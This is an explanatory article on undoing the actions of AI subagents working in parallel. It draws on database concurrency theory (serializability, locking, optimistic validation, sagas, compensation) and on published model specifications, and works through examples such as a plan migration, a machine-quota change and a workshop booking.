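# Reversibility and rollback of actions spread across many AI subagents

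## What undoing a multi-agent run means

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, querying databases, sending messages and starting other programs. Since about 2023, developers have also built systems in which several agents work on different parts of one task at the same time, usually to finish sooner. The reversibility of such a system is the extent to which a person or a program can undo what the agents did. Undoing a single agent's work depends largely on good records and saved copies, but it is harder with several agents because another agent may have read, overwritten or acted on a change before anyone decides to undo it.

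*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) describes how these systems work. Each agent runs in a loop. The model proposes a tool call, a structured request such as running a command or updating a database row. A surrounding program, the harness, checks whether the agent has permission, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model never touches a file directly, so every change it makes goes through the harness, where a program could record it. Above the agents is an orchestrator, a program or another agent that splits the task, hands the parts to subagents and collects the results. A run is everything the orchestrator and its subagents do for one task.

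Suppose a software company wants to retire a subscription plan called Legacy and move its customers to one called Standard. The orchestrator starts three subagents at once. The code subagent removes the Legacy pricing rules from the code repository. The database subagent changes the plan in each Legacy customer's record. The mailing subagent reads the customer database, builds a mailing list of everyone on Standard and sends them the plan's terms. An hour later, someone remembers that the company had promised Legacy customers their old price until the end of the year, and wants the run undone.

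The code, the customer records and the mailing list are shared state, meaning anything that more than one agent can read or change. The message in a customer's inbox is an external effect, meaning a change in a system that neither the agents nor the orchestrator controls.

### Published norms on reversible action

OpenAI has written rules for its models about actions of this kind. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says it expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. It added specific principles for agents in September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

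The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out how a model should keep its actions reversible. The model should favour approaches that disrupt little and are, where possible, "easily reversible", and prefer those it can reverse itself to those the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it can back up the state, try a dry run, document its actions and how to reverse them, and keep its work legible to people who may have to step in. In OpenAI's example, a model asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead.

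OpenAI counts delegating to a subagent as a side effect that a model should minimize, since the subagent may cause further side effects. It also requires a model that delegates to ensure that all its subagents, and their subagents in turn, keep to the scope agreed with the user and respect later changes to it, including a request to stop.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, regrouping its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The section on side effects moved from "root" level, which neither developers nor users can override, to "user" level, which users can explicitly override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) regrets this change but relays an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference given what users could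 already do. The revision also adds a note against using delegation to get around restrictions, and a root-level rule that models treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation.

The October 2025 rules apply to each agent separately. Every subagent inherits the same limits, but the rules do not address whether two subagents' changes, each easy to reverse alone, can still be reversed once both are in place. The 2026 note on delegation concerns evasion, which does not occur in the Legacy example. OpenAI wants models to avoid "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" and counts delegation as a side effect, so it seems fair to infer from the 2025 text that a conscientious orchestrator should also consider the joint result. However, this reading gives the orchestrator no test to apply.

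Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company treats as the final authority on its vision for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

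Mraz and colleagues argue that guarantees about shared state have to come from a deterministic program that records what agents read and write and enforces an order on those operations, however the model behaves. They expect this need to remain as models improve, because people will trust stronger models with longer tasks, more parallel agents and more consequential side effects, all of which create more state to coordinate.

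### Four operations and three sizes of undo

People use "undo" for at least four different operations, and an action can be reversible under one of them and not under another.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state, such as this morning's version of the repository or a backup of the database. For agents, the saved state is often a checkpoint, which holds an agent's conversation, its files, or both. Rollback works even if nobody knows what the agents did, but it erases every change made since the save, including changes the agents didn't make. For example, restoring a nine o'clock database backup at ten also deletes any orders customers placed in that hour.

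An inverse is a new operation that exactly cancels an earlier one, such as removing an address that a subagent added to a list. It leaves other people's work alone, but it needs information that the original change may have destroyed. For example, the database subagent's update changed the Legacy customers' value to "Standard", which other customers already had, so no calculation on the result can recover who was on Legacy. An inverse exists only if somebody saved the old values first. Mraz and colleagues propose that every operation in an outside system should be labelled to show whether it is read-only, repeatable without further effect, or reversible, and should come with its inverse. They see the tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, as an early step towards this.

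Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund. Here, it would be a second email correcting the first, so customers would end up reading both.

The remaining option is to repair forward, which means leaving the changes in place and fixing what is wrong with them. The company could keep everyone on Standard and give a temporary discount to the customers it made the promise to. Mraz and colleagues call this semantic recovery and regard it as something agents can do that ordinary database transactions cannot. A transaction typically aborts when it runs into a conflict, while an agent can inspect the conflict and revise its decisions. The repair succeeds if the resulting state meets a set of required conditions, called invariants, such as that the code compiles and passes its tests.

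Forward repair therefore depends on its invariants to catch errors, and an example in the same paper shows how they can miss one. Several agents remove an outdated argument from Django, a framework for building websites. Two of them write setup code in the same test file, and a merge silently keeps only one version. The tests still pass even though the other agent's setup never ran, so an agent repairing the code until the tests passed would have left the error in place.

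Restoring and inverting return the items they cover to their old state. Compensation and forward repair end in a new state that somebody has to judge acceptable, so a claim that a run "can be undone" is much weaker if it relies on these two methods.

The company also has to choose whether to undo one tool call (a single wrong row), one subagent's work (the mailing list, but not the new code) or the whole run. Mraz and colleagues leave open which of these units suits long agent tasks, but they propose a way to support more than one. Every tool call would carry an identifier to every system it reaches. Identifiers would nest, so the orchestrator could abort a subagent's part without aborting the task above it.

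Undoing one subagent's work can be harder than undoing the whole run. If nobody else used the systems in the meantime, the company can undo the whole run by restoring each system to a copy from before the start, without working out which subagent did what. To undo only the database subagent's work, somebody has to separate its changes from everyone else's and then deal with the mailing list, which the mailing subagent built from the changed records. Further undoing that is needed because other agents used the work being undone is called a cascade.

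Undoing the whole run poses a separate problem because all the systems must return to the same logical point. Mraz and colleagues note that reverting any one system is well understood, but nobody has worked out how to coordinate rollback across the mix of systems that a single agent may touch. If the repository had the new code but the database had the old plans, Legacy customers would have no pricing rules.

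### Where the state lives

Which of these operations are available depends on where the changed state is. Mraz and colleagues distinguish three scopes of state and ask who can observe each one, whether anyone can revert it, and whether anyone can reproduce it after a failure.

| Scope | Contents | Who can observe it | Can it be reverted? | Can it be reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an agent | Context, tool calls in progress, private files | That agent only | Yes, through a sandbox or snapshot | The files and other products, but not the context |
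| In the orchestrator | Plan, task status, record of which task depends on which | The orchestrator | Yes, the orchestrator owns it | Yes, from its log |
| Outside both | Repositories, databases, web services | Everyone with access | If the system held the change back before it took effect; otherwise only compensation remains | Only if repeating the action has no further effect |

The orchestrator's own state causes the least trouble. State inside an agent is harder to recover because its most valuable part, the context, comes from earlier model outputs, and rerunning the model samples different ones. Mraz and colleagues describe a subagent that crashes after reasoning through several possible edits but before writing any. The repository is unharmed, but there is no record of what the subagent had decided. Its replacement has to redo the reasoning or use whatever partial changes it finds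 to guess how far the first subagent got.

Most of the damage can happen in outside state. The company can restore some of this state, such as its repository, but it cannot retrieve an email from someone else's inbox. A local copy of the code can keep a change away from the outside world until the orchestrator has checked it, while a third-party service may show the effect at once, to people who act on it before any later task reveals a problem. Repeating a request may also produce a second email or payment. One precaution is an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat and act only once.

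Most of the evidence about agents comes from programming, which is a favourable case because version control makes changes easy to stage and roll back. Mraz and colleagues point out that supply chains, scheduling and incident response have nothing comparable, and that effects there are visible immediately and often irreversible.

### Reversible steps and an irreversible run

Suppose the folder with the company's code also contains an export, a file listing every customer and their plan, which version control does not track. The code subagent finds the same information in the database and deletes the file, since anyone could produce the export again. Meanwhile, the database subagent is about to overwrite the plans. It finds the old values in the export and goes ahead, since anyone could restore them from the file. Each step was reversible when the subagent checked. But if both subagents check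 before either makes its change, the record of who was on Legacy is lost from both places, and nobody can rebuild it without an older backup.

This would not have happened if the subagents had worked one after the other. If the code subagent had finished first, the database subagent would have found no export and could have saved the old values itself. If the database subagent had finished first, the code subagent would have seen that the export no longer matched the database and could have kept the export. In database theory, a concurrent run is serializable if its outcome is the same as if the agents had worked one after another in some order. This run is not serializable because neither order would have produced its outcome.

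A check for overlapping edits would miss the problem, because the two subagents change different things. The vocabulary of Mraz and colleagues does capture it. A task's footprint is the set of items it reads, $R$, together with the set it writes, $W$, across all three scopes. Tasks 1 and 2 conflict if one writes an item that the other reads or writes:

$$W_1 \cap (R_2 \cup W_2) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad W_2 \cap R_1 \neq \emptyset$$

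Here each subagent writes exactly what the other has read. Database researchers call this pattern write skew. Mraz and colleagues describe it in code, where one agent sees no references to a definition and removes it, while another sees the definition and adds a reference. The two edits merge without a conflict, but the program is broken. In the Legacy example, the broken invariant is that at least one copy of the old values survives, so the run can no longer be undone.

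Such a conflict is hard to notice in time because an agent's footprint emerges only as the agent works. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything an agent observes through its tool calls and task inputs. They report that most current orchestrators track the order in which tasks run but not the data each task uses, and they know of none that tracks conflicts across all three scopes.

It seems more useful to treat reversibility as a property of an action together with the state around it, which other agents can change. A stricter definition would say the two steps were never reversible, because each relied on a copy that the subagent did not control. But hardly anything would be reversible under that definition, since every undo relies on some record surviving until somebody needs it. If reversibility depends on the surrounding state, a run can be irreversible, at least in principle,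 even though every step in it was reversible when an agent took it. It is still unclear how often this happens in real systems, and which ways of arranging the agents, their copies and their tools prevent it.

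## Theory: undoing one agent's changes when others have built on them

Suppose a setting in a shared database limits a company to renting 100 cloud machines. Agent A reads this quota and raises it to 120. Agent B reads 120 and raises it to 150. Agent C reads 150 and rents 150 machines. Somebody then finds that A had no good reason to raise the quota, and wants to undo A's change but keep B's.

One method is to restore the value that A overwrote. That gives 100 and erases B's change as well. Another is to subtract the 20 that A added, which gives 130. This is right if B wanted 30 more machines whatever the quota was, but B may have had a different reason for writing 150:

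| Why B wrote 150 | Quota if A had never acted |
|---|---|
| B's job needed 30 machines more than the current quota | 130 |
| The company's jobs needed 150 machines in total | 150 |
| B raises any quota that runs low by a quarter | 125 |
| B took A's increase as a sign that managers had approved an expansion | 100 |

All four cases leave the same values in the database, so the right answer can't be calculated from those values. C's 150 rented machines exceed the quota whether it goes back to 100 or to 130.

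Database researchers have worked on this kind of problem for ordinary programs since the 1970s. Their unit of work is the transaction, one execution of a program that reads and writes shared items. A transaction ends either with a commit, which makes its changes final, or with an abort, after which the database removes all its effects. According to *The Problem*, the first chapter of Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman's textbook (1987), an abort should give each item the value it would have had if the transaction had never taken place. If we treat each agent's task as a transaction, undoing A's change has the same goal.

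### Conflicts and serial order

When two agents' operations conflict, their order matters for an undo. In a write-then-read conflict, such as B reading the 120 that A wrote, the reader's later work may depend on the earlier change. In a read-then-write conflict, such as A reading 100 before B writes 150, the reader's information goes out of date. In a write-then-write conflict, such as B replacing A's 120 with 150, only the later value remains.

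A precedence graph shows how the conflicts in a run fit together. It has a node for each committed transaction and an arrow from $T_i$ to $T_j$ whenever an operation of $T_i$ conflicts with a later operation of $T_j$. *Serializability Theory*, the second chapter of the same textbook, proves that a run is serializable exactly when this graph has no cycle. Without a cycle, it is possible to list the transactions so that every arrow points forward. Running them one at a time in that order keeps every conflicting pair in its original order, so every read returns the same value as before. With a cycle, each transaction in it would have to run before itself. (The theorem uses a slightly narrow definition, under which two runs are equivalent only if they order all conflicting operations alike. A few runs with a cycle still have the effect of a serial run, but a scheduler that admitted exactly those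 as well would almost certainly be too slow to use.)

The textbook's example of a harmful cycle is a bank account that holds \$1,000 when two customers deposit \$100 and \$100,000 at about the same time. Both deposit programs read \$1,000. One writes \$101,000, the other then writes \$1,100, and the larger deposit is lost. Each program read the balance before the other wrote it, so there are arrows in both directions between them. The deleted export in the Legacy example involves the same kind of cycle, since each subagent read what the other then changed.

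The quota run has arrows from A to B, from A to C and from B to C. These arrows form no cycle, so the run is equivalent to A, B and C working in turn. A run can therefore be serializable even when there is no clean way to undo A's change.

### Locking and optimistic control

Databases mainly use two methods to keep cycles out of the graph. Locking makes transactions wait before they access an item, while optimistic control lets them run without waiting and checks for conflicts at the end.

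The standard form of locking is two-phase locking, which *Two Phase Locking*, the textbook's third chapter, reduces to these rules:

1. A transaction needs a read lock to read an item and a write lock to write it. Several transactions can hold read locks on one item, but a write lock excludes everyone else. A transaction that cannot get its lock waits.
2. The transaction keeps each lock at least until the database has carried out the operation.
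3. Once the transaction has released any lock, it cannot obtain another.

Banning new locks after the first release prevents cycles. Suppose one agent reads the quota and then writes the budget, while another writes both. If the first agent released the quota before locking the budget, the second could change both in between. The second agent would then come after the first on the quota but before it on the budget, which is a cycle.

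Locking can also stop work entirely. If A and B both hold read locks on the quota and both want to write it, each waits forever for the other to release its lock. According to the textbook, this deadlock is common when transactions scan many items and then update a few of them, which is also how a coding agent tends to work through a repository. The database breaks the deadlock by aborting one of the transactions, preferably one that has done little work and is easy to abort. A conservative variant avoids deadlock by making each transaction lock everything it will need before it starts. But a program that decides what to read next based on what it has just read must lock every item it might touch. An agent finds out what it needs only as it works, so it might have to lock nearly everything.

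Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed doing without locks. A transaction goes through three phases:

1. In the read phase, it reads whatever it likes and makes all its changes in private copies.
2. In the validation phase, the database compares its footprint with those of other transactions.
3. In the write phase, which follows only if validation succeeds, the private copies replace the shared items. If validation fails, the database discards the copies and the transaction starts again.

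Each transaction gets a number at the end of its read phase. Transaction $T_j$ passes validation if at least one of these conditions holds for every lower-numbered $T_i$:

- $T_i$ finished writing before $T_j$ began reading.
- $T_i$ wrote nothing that $T_j$ read, and finished writing before $T_j$ began writing.
- $T_i$ wrote nothing that $T_j$ read or wrote, and finished its read phase before $T_j$ finished its own.

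Suppose A and B both read a quota of 100, and A changes it to 120 and validates first. B then fails validation because A wrote an item that B had read. B starts again, reads 120, and decides what to do with it.

This method relies on conflicts being rare. Kung and Robinson note that if two processes each pick one of $n$ items at random, a lock is needed only about once every $n$ transactions. A transaction that keeps failing validation may never finish, so they suggest eventually letting it run while blocking all others, which amounts to locking the whole database. Long read phases are also a problem, because the database must keep a record of what every other transaction wrote in the meantime. They assumed that very long read phases would be rare, and let a transaction fail if it outlasts those records. An agent's read phase includes the time the model spends generating text, so long read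 phases would be normal.

### Which operations have to wait

Basic two-phase locking still lets a transaction release a write lock before it commits. Suppose B reads A's 120 during such a gap, writes 150 and commits, and A then aborts. If the database leaves B alone, B's result rests on a value that should never have existed. If it aborts B, it breaks the promise it made when B committed. Bernstein and colleagues define three progressively stronger properties that rule this out, each at the price of some waiting:

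| Property of the run | What has to wait | Effect on the quota run | If A aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | A commit, until every transaction that the committing one read from has committed | B and C can work at once, but B cannot commit before A, or C before B | B and C abort too |
| Cascade-free | A read, until every earlier writer of the item has committed or aborted | B cannot read the quota until A has finished | Only A aborts |
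| Strict | A read or a write, until every earlier writer of the item has committed or aborted | Even an agent that sets the quota without reading it has to wait for A | Only A aborts, and its saved value is the right one to restore |

Requiring only recoverability makes transactions wait the least, but one abort can force an uncontrollable number of others, and the database has to record which transactions read from which others. Practical databases therefore avoid cascading aborts.

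An agent should also wait before overwriting a value that another agent's unfinished transaction has written. Suppose A changes the quota from 100 to 120 and agent E then sets it to 200 without reading it. If A aborts, restoring the value saved before A's write would set the quota to 100, but the right value is E's 200. If E then aborts too, restoring the value saved before E's write would set it to 120, which came from A's aborted transaction, and the right value is 100. Making E wait for A prevents both errors. Almost all implementations of two-phase locking do this by holding write locks until the transaction ends. With agents, this means B may sit idle until A finishes its whole task, which could take many minutes.

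These properties are independent of serializability. In the Legacy example, neither subagent read or overwrote anything the other had written, so the run was strict, but it still destroyed both copies of the old values. The quota run is serializable, but it is not recoverable if B commits before A. A system needs both kinds of protection to keep its agents' work reversible.

Even together, they have gaps. Bernstein and colleagues describe a user who reads one transaction's output on a screen and types something based on it into another transaction. If the first one aborts, the second should abort too, but the database has no record of the connection. They suggest holding back a transaction's output until it commits. This works if the transaction needs no reply before it commits. C could hold back its request to rent machines in the same way, unless its next step is to install software on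 them.

The protection also ends when the transaction commits. If the harness sends each tool call to the database as a separate transaction, A's change becomes final as soon as the call returns, long before anyone has checked A's task. Someone who finds the mistake an hour later can't roll the change back, because databases are designed never to undo a committed transaction.

### Working out what to undo

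A log of reads and writes can still show which work depends on A's change. A transaction $T_j$ reads from $T_i$ if $T_i$ made the last write to some item before $T_j$ read it, leaving out any writer that had already aborted. The set to undo starts with A and grows until nothing more joins it:

$$U_0 = \{A\}, \qquad U_{k+1} = U_k \cup \{T_j : T_j \text{ read from some } T_i \in U_k\}$$

Here $U_1 = \{A, B\}$, because B read A's 120, and $U_2 = \{A, B, C\}$, because C read B's 150, even though C never read a value that A wrote. The set excludes agents that read the quota while it was still 100 and agents that later overwrote the quota without reading it. An undo spreads only through write-then-read conflicts, although write-then-write conflicts still determine which value to restore.

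The company would then work backwards, first dealing with C's machines, then returning the quota from 150 to 120, and finally from 120 to 100. B and C can then redo their tasks. The company doesn't have to guess why B wrote 150, because B decides again starting from a quota of 100. However, B and C also repeat work that had nothing to do with the quota.

Some of this undoing is probably unnecessary. The theory assumes that each value a transaction writes depends on everything it had already read, because the database has no information about how the program used what it read. If B needed 150 machines in total, for example, undoing its work achieves nothing. On the same assumption, anything B wrote before reading the quota could safely stay, so a system that logs individual tool calls could undo less than one that treats B's task as a single unit.

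### Changes that can be undone separately

Two changes commute if making them in either order has the same effect, including any values they return. In an example from *Serializability Theory*, an operation that adds 1 to a counter and returns nothing commutes with other additions and subtractions, but not with reads or with writes that set a fixed value. If A had used a tool that adds 20 and B a tool that adds 30, and neither had looked at the total, subtracting 20 would undo A's change and leave B's intact. A tool's design therefore partly determines whether its effects can be undone separately. If the tool also returned the new total, the dependency would come back, and C's reading of the quota brings it back too.

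People who edit a document together often want to undo changes that others have already seen. Prakash and Knister (1994), in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, designed a method for this and built it into DistEdit, a toolkit for making group text editors. They wanted the document to end up as if the unwanted operation had never happened but all the others had. Undoing an operation other than the latest one is called selective undo. In their method, the program moves the unwanted operation forward through the history, step by step:

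1. It checks whether the operation conflicts with the next one in the history. If so, and if nobody has undone that next operation, it refuses the undo.
2. Otherwise it swaps the two, adjusting their details so that the result stays the same.
3. When the unwanted operation reaches the end of the history, the program applies its inverse.

For example, one user inserts "x" at position 4 of the text "abcd", then another inserts "y" at position 1, which gives "yabcxd". The inverse of the first insertion would delete the character at position 4, which is now "c". Moving the first insertion past the second changes its position to 5, so the program deletes the "x".

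Prakash and Knister also show what goes wrong if a program applies inverses without checking for conflicts. A user doubles the radius of a circle from 6 to 12, and someone then sets it to 4. Halving the radius to undo the doubling gives 2, a size the circle never had. Undoing both operations gives 6 if the later one is undone first, and 12 if the doubling is.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a conflict. Prakash and Knister consider a user who changes a paper's abstract and a second user who reads the new abstract and then edits another section. The edits do not overlap, but the second may depend on the first. In Prakash and Knister's experience, a program should not refuse an undo that the user could carry out by ordinary editing, which favours treating the two edits as independent. That seems reasonable when both users can reread the paper, but it is riskier with agents, because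 there may be nobody checking whether the other section still makes sense.

Later work answers the question in different ways. *Baseline* (2025) also aims for the state that would exist if the operation had never happened, but notes that deleting the operation from the history is not enough, because later operations may depend on its effects. Its method computes the inverse of the old operation and lets later operations override that inverse, so the undo has no effect if someone has since written to the same place.

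Stewen and Kleppmann (2024), in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, tested six products: Google Sheets, Google Slides, Microsoft Excel Online, Microsoft PowerPoint Online, Figma and Miro Boards. In a typical case, user A colours a black rectangle red, user B colours it green, and A presses undo. In every product except Miro, which disabled A's undo, the rectangle (or the equivalent spreadsheet cell) returned to its state before A's change, which erased B's change too. A redo then brought B's green back. Stewen and Kleppmann think the common behaviour suits users because they can be expected to know about their own changes but not about everyone else's.

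Applied to the quota, these methods give quite different results:

| Method of undoing A's change | Quota afterwards | What happens to B's change |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the value from before A's own change (five of the products that Stewen and Kleppmann tested) | 100 | Disappears |
| Refuse because B has changed the same item (Miro; Prakash and Knister) | 150 | Stays, as does A's |
| Let later writes override the undo (*Baseline*) | 150 | Stays |
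| Subtract what A added | 130 | Stays as an increase of 30 |
| Undo everyone who read from A, then rerun them | 100 at first, then whatever B decides | B makes it again, or not |

Only undoing and rerunning the dependents deals with C's machines. In *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor*, Yu (2016) wrote that nearly three decades of research had produced no practical selective undo for collaborative editing, and added one to the Emacs text editor. The products Stewen and Kleppmann tested eight years later still offered only the simpler kinds of undo.

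### What is different about language-model agents

An agent may list a directory, search a repository and read a long log before it changes one line, and any of this could have influenced the change, whereas a program that transfers money may read only two balances. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything an agent observes and treating its searches like database queries for all items that meet some condition. Even a search that finds nothing then counts as a read, because a file that another agent creates later might have changed the result. Tracing who read from whom through such large read sets should catch most real dependencies, but it could also mark most of the run for undoing. If the orchestrator tracked only the files that agents edit, it would mark far less but miss many agents that had relied on the bad value.

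The value also stays in the agent's context after someone reverts it. If the quota returns to 100 while B is still working, B may still act on the 120 it read or include it in its report to the orchestrator. A complete undo would return B's conversation to a checkpoint from before it read the quota. Telling B that the value has changed takes less work, but leaves in place all the reasoning B based on 120.

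Subagents learn things from the orchestrator's instructions and one another's summaries, as well as from the database. The textbook assumes that transactions affect one another only through the database, and allows messages between them only if the database stores them. If B learned about the new quota from a summary, a log of database operations would not show this, and the calculation of what to undo would leave B out.

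A more basic difficulty with reruns is that the goal of restoring the value an item would have had without A assumes there is only one such value. That holds for a deterministic program with the same inputs, but a language model usually samples its output, so B might choose 130 on one rerun and 125 on another. Either may be a good decision, but neither shows what B would have done the first time without A. The rerun may also change files that B left alone before, and other agents may have read those files since.

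With forward repair, the orchestrator can avoid the rerun by asking B whether 150 still makes sense, given that A's increase was a mistake. B's answer would be a new judgement rather than a record of why it wrote 150, but that judgement may be all the company needs.

### Machine-checked proofs for multi-agent systems

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) adapts this theory to language-model agents and proves parts of it with software that checks each step. In Khan's model, an agent reads some items from a shared store along with the list of available tools. It then spends seconds to minutes generating a plan, and finally writes all its changes to the store at once. Other agents can write to the store while the agent is generating its plan.

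Khan proves results about four anomalies, which are relatives of known database problems:

- Stale generation means that an agent acts on a value that another agent changed while the first was generating. For example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June, the user changes it to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books a flight for the 14th.
- A causal cascade means that an agent's work remains in place although work it depended on has aborted. In the quota example, this would happen if A aborted and B's change stayed.
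- Tool-effect reordering means that the effects of an agent's actions take place in a different order from the one it intended.
- A phantom tool is one that an agent chooses from the list but that somebody removes before the agent uses it.

In symbols, operation $i$ is stale if another agent's operation $j$ wrote an item $c$ that $i$ had read, with a different value from the one $i$ saw, and

$$\text{read time}_i < \text{write time}_j < \text{write time}_i$$

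Giving each agent a fixed snapshot of the store does not prevent this, because the flight agent's snapshot would be consistent but still contain the wrong date. The system also has to ensure that nothing the agent read has changed by the time it writes, much as Kung and Robinson's validation does.

Khan built three systems that coordinate agents and proved which of them prevent stale generation. One uses locks, and another uses snapshots and checks at the end that what the agent read is still current. Both always prevent it. The third skips this check for operations that write nothing, so the proof covers it only if every operation writes something. In tests on a task of sorting incoming items, it failed to prevent stale generation in about 3% of cases. Kung and Robinson anticipated this problem in 1981 and required validation even for a transaction that only returns an answer, because the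 answer may be wrong. In Khan's tests, preventing stale generation increased token use by anything from almost nothing to a factor of 2.3, depending on the method and the model.

Khan's result on causal cascades is the most relevant to undo. Khan proved that a system which records what each operation depends on, and aborts the dependents of anything that aborts, never leaves an operation in place after aborting one it depends on. Khan also tested the system with models from three families, in sessions where a supervising agent could retract its plan after other agents had read it. The supervisors did so in 0%, 15.5% and 44.5% of sessions, depending on the model. The system prevented a cascade in all 120 sessions with a retraction, while the unprotected version left corrupted results. For reordering and phantom tools, Khan verified working code and tested it on simulated schedules, but not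 with live agents.

Khan also wrote programs that detect the anomalies in logs, and proved that each program flags exactly the cases that fit its specification. For cascades, the specification is broader than the anomaly itself, because ordinary logs do not record what depended on what. The detector flags any value that an agent read but no surviving operation wrote, including harmless initial values that nobody logged. A developer can avoid these false alarms by logging the initial values as writes.

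The proofs assume a single store with no separate copies, where each operation's changes take effect together. They also assume two basic facts about how the code represents data, and that the computer's locks behave like those in the model. Since an abort cannot undo external effects, Khan argues that the system must abort dependents before they act on the outside world. In the quota example, C would have to delay its rental until A's change was final. The proof covers only dependencies the system has recorded, so it would not help if B had learned about the quota from a message that bypassed the store.

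Khan's model treats a language model's output as fixed by what the model reads. The proofs do not need this assumption, since they concern what the log contains. The assumption matters for interpreting the log, because a changed value in an agent's read set does not show that the agent would have acted differently. Khan measured how often the new value changed the agent's decision in flagged cases. The share ranged from 0% for an agent that produced its work independently to 100% for one that assessed other agents' work. Undoing B's work because it read 120 would therefore be wasteful if B resembles the independent producer, but keeping its 150 would be a mistake if B resembles the assessor.

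## Theory: effects outside the system that can be offset but not erased

A database can erase the effects of an aborted transaction because it controls every copy of the data, but an orchestrator doesn't control a booking in a hotel's computer or an email in a guest's inbox. Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to arrange a workshop, and it assigns separate subagents to book five hotel rooms, pay a caterer's deposit, hire a hall and email the invitations. If the hall turns out to be unavailable after the other subagents have finished, the company can only compensate, by cancelling the rooms, asking for the deposit back and writing to the guests again.

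### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with transactions so long that they hold up everyone else's. They proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, which can interleave with other people's work. They called the sequence a saga. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating step $C_i$, and the database guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step completes, or the saga stops after some step $j$ and the database runs the compensations backwards:

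$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1$$

Suppose the steps for the workshop are to book rooms, pay a deposit, reserve a hall and send invitations. If the hall is already taken, the saga compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, first requesting a refund of the deposit and then cancelling the rooms. In this order, each compensation starts from the state its own step left behind, provided nobody else has changed that state.

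Each step commits as soon as it finishes, so no lock lasts longer than one step. This suits agents, whose tasks may take hours. But everyone else can see the intermediate states. Another subagent may read in the accounts that the company has paid the caterer, and then cut the travel budget to make up for it. Taken as a single transaction, a saga isn't recoverable in the database sense, because others can commit work based on something the saga later withdraws.

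Compensations also have to succeed. An ordinary transaction may abort, but a compensation that stops halfway leaves the run neither done nor undone, so the system has to keep retrying it, even after a crash. Retrying does little good if the caterer refuses the refund. Some steps have no full compensation. The University of Washington course slide *Compensating Transactions* advises designers to provide a compensation for every type of transaction, but notes that some actions, such as firing a missile and certain money transfers, have no complete one.

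It seems sensible to put such steps after everything that might fail. For the workshop, that means sending the invitations only once the company has the hall. An orchestrator that starts all four subagents at once to save time gives up this protection.

### Compensation after others have acted

The theory needs more care once other transactions have used the result of the step being compensated. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, set three requirements for a compensation $C$ of a transaction $T$:

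1. If $C$ runs immediately after $T$, the two together change nothing.
2. No other transaction sees a half-finished compensation.
3. If a condition held before $T$, and the transactions that depend on $T$ guarantee it when they finish, it still holds after $C$.

Even requirement 1 is easy to get wrong. *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing* (Even and Spelt) describes an operation that adds a link to a set. Removing the link is the wrong inverse if the link was already in the set, because the operation changed nothing and the removal would delete something that an earlier operation had added. In the paper's version, the operation returns whether it changed anything, and the inverse receives that result along with the original inputs. The paper also translates such operations into logic so that a theorem prover can check requirement 1 for every possible state of the database.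 An agent's tool for adding a guest to a list has the same problem and needs the same return value.

When others have acted in between, the strictest aim is to end up where their work alone would have led. Write $S$ for the state at the start and $D$ for the combined work of the dependent transactions, and suppose that $T$ and $C$ each run without interruption. The aim is then $C(D(T(S))) = D(S)$. It is met if $C$ and $D$ commute:

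$$C(D(T(S))) = D(C(T(S))) = D(S)$$

The first step swaps $C$ and $D$, and the second uses requirement 1. Additions to a counter fit this pattern as long as nobody reads the total.

The pattern usually fails when a dependent transaction involves a decision. Suppose 95 of the hotel's 100 rooms are taken, and the subagent books the last five. Another customer asks for three, and the hotel turns them away. The subagent then cancels its booking, but that doesn't bring the other customer back. The hotel now has 95 rooms taken, when it would have had 98 if the subagent had never booked.

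Korth and colleagues allow for outcomes like this with a weaker standard. Let $Q$ be a condition that matters, such as "the hotel has not sold more than 100 rooms". The compensation is acceptable if $Q$ holds in the actual outcome whenever it would have held without $T$:

$$Q(D(S)) \Rightarrow Q(C(D(T(S))))$$

The cancellation passes this test, but it would fail if $Q$ were "the hotel has accepted every request that it would have had room for without the workshop". Whether a compensation is sound therefore depends on which conditions somebody thought to include.

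A compensation can sometimes repair other subagents' results. Suppose one subagent records caterers' quotes of \$4,000, \$5,000 and \$9,000, and another calculates their average as \$6,000. The \$9,000 quote turns out to be for a different event. The compensation deletes it and corrects the average to $(3 \times 6{,}000 - 9{,}000)/2 = 4{,}500$ dollars, so the second subagent doesn't have to start again. This works because the log records that the second subagent took an average, and there is a formula for correcting one. If that subagent had used the average to choose a caterer, there would be no such formula for correcting the choice.

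Language-model agents are nearly always in the same position as the subagent that chose a caterer. They may decide differently on a rerun, so $D(S)$ isn't a single state for them. An orchestrator will therefore usually have to rely on the weaker standard and, as with forward repair, somebody has to write down $Q$ first.

### Messages that have already left

Saving the agents' state more often doesn't make it possible to unsend messages. Suppose the harness saves the mailing subagent's state at 10:00, the subagent sends the invitations at 10:05, and the harness restores the saved state at 10:10. The subagent now has no record of sending the invitations, but the guests still have them.

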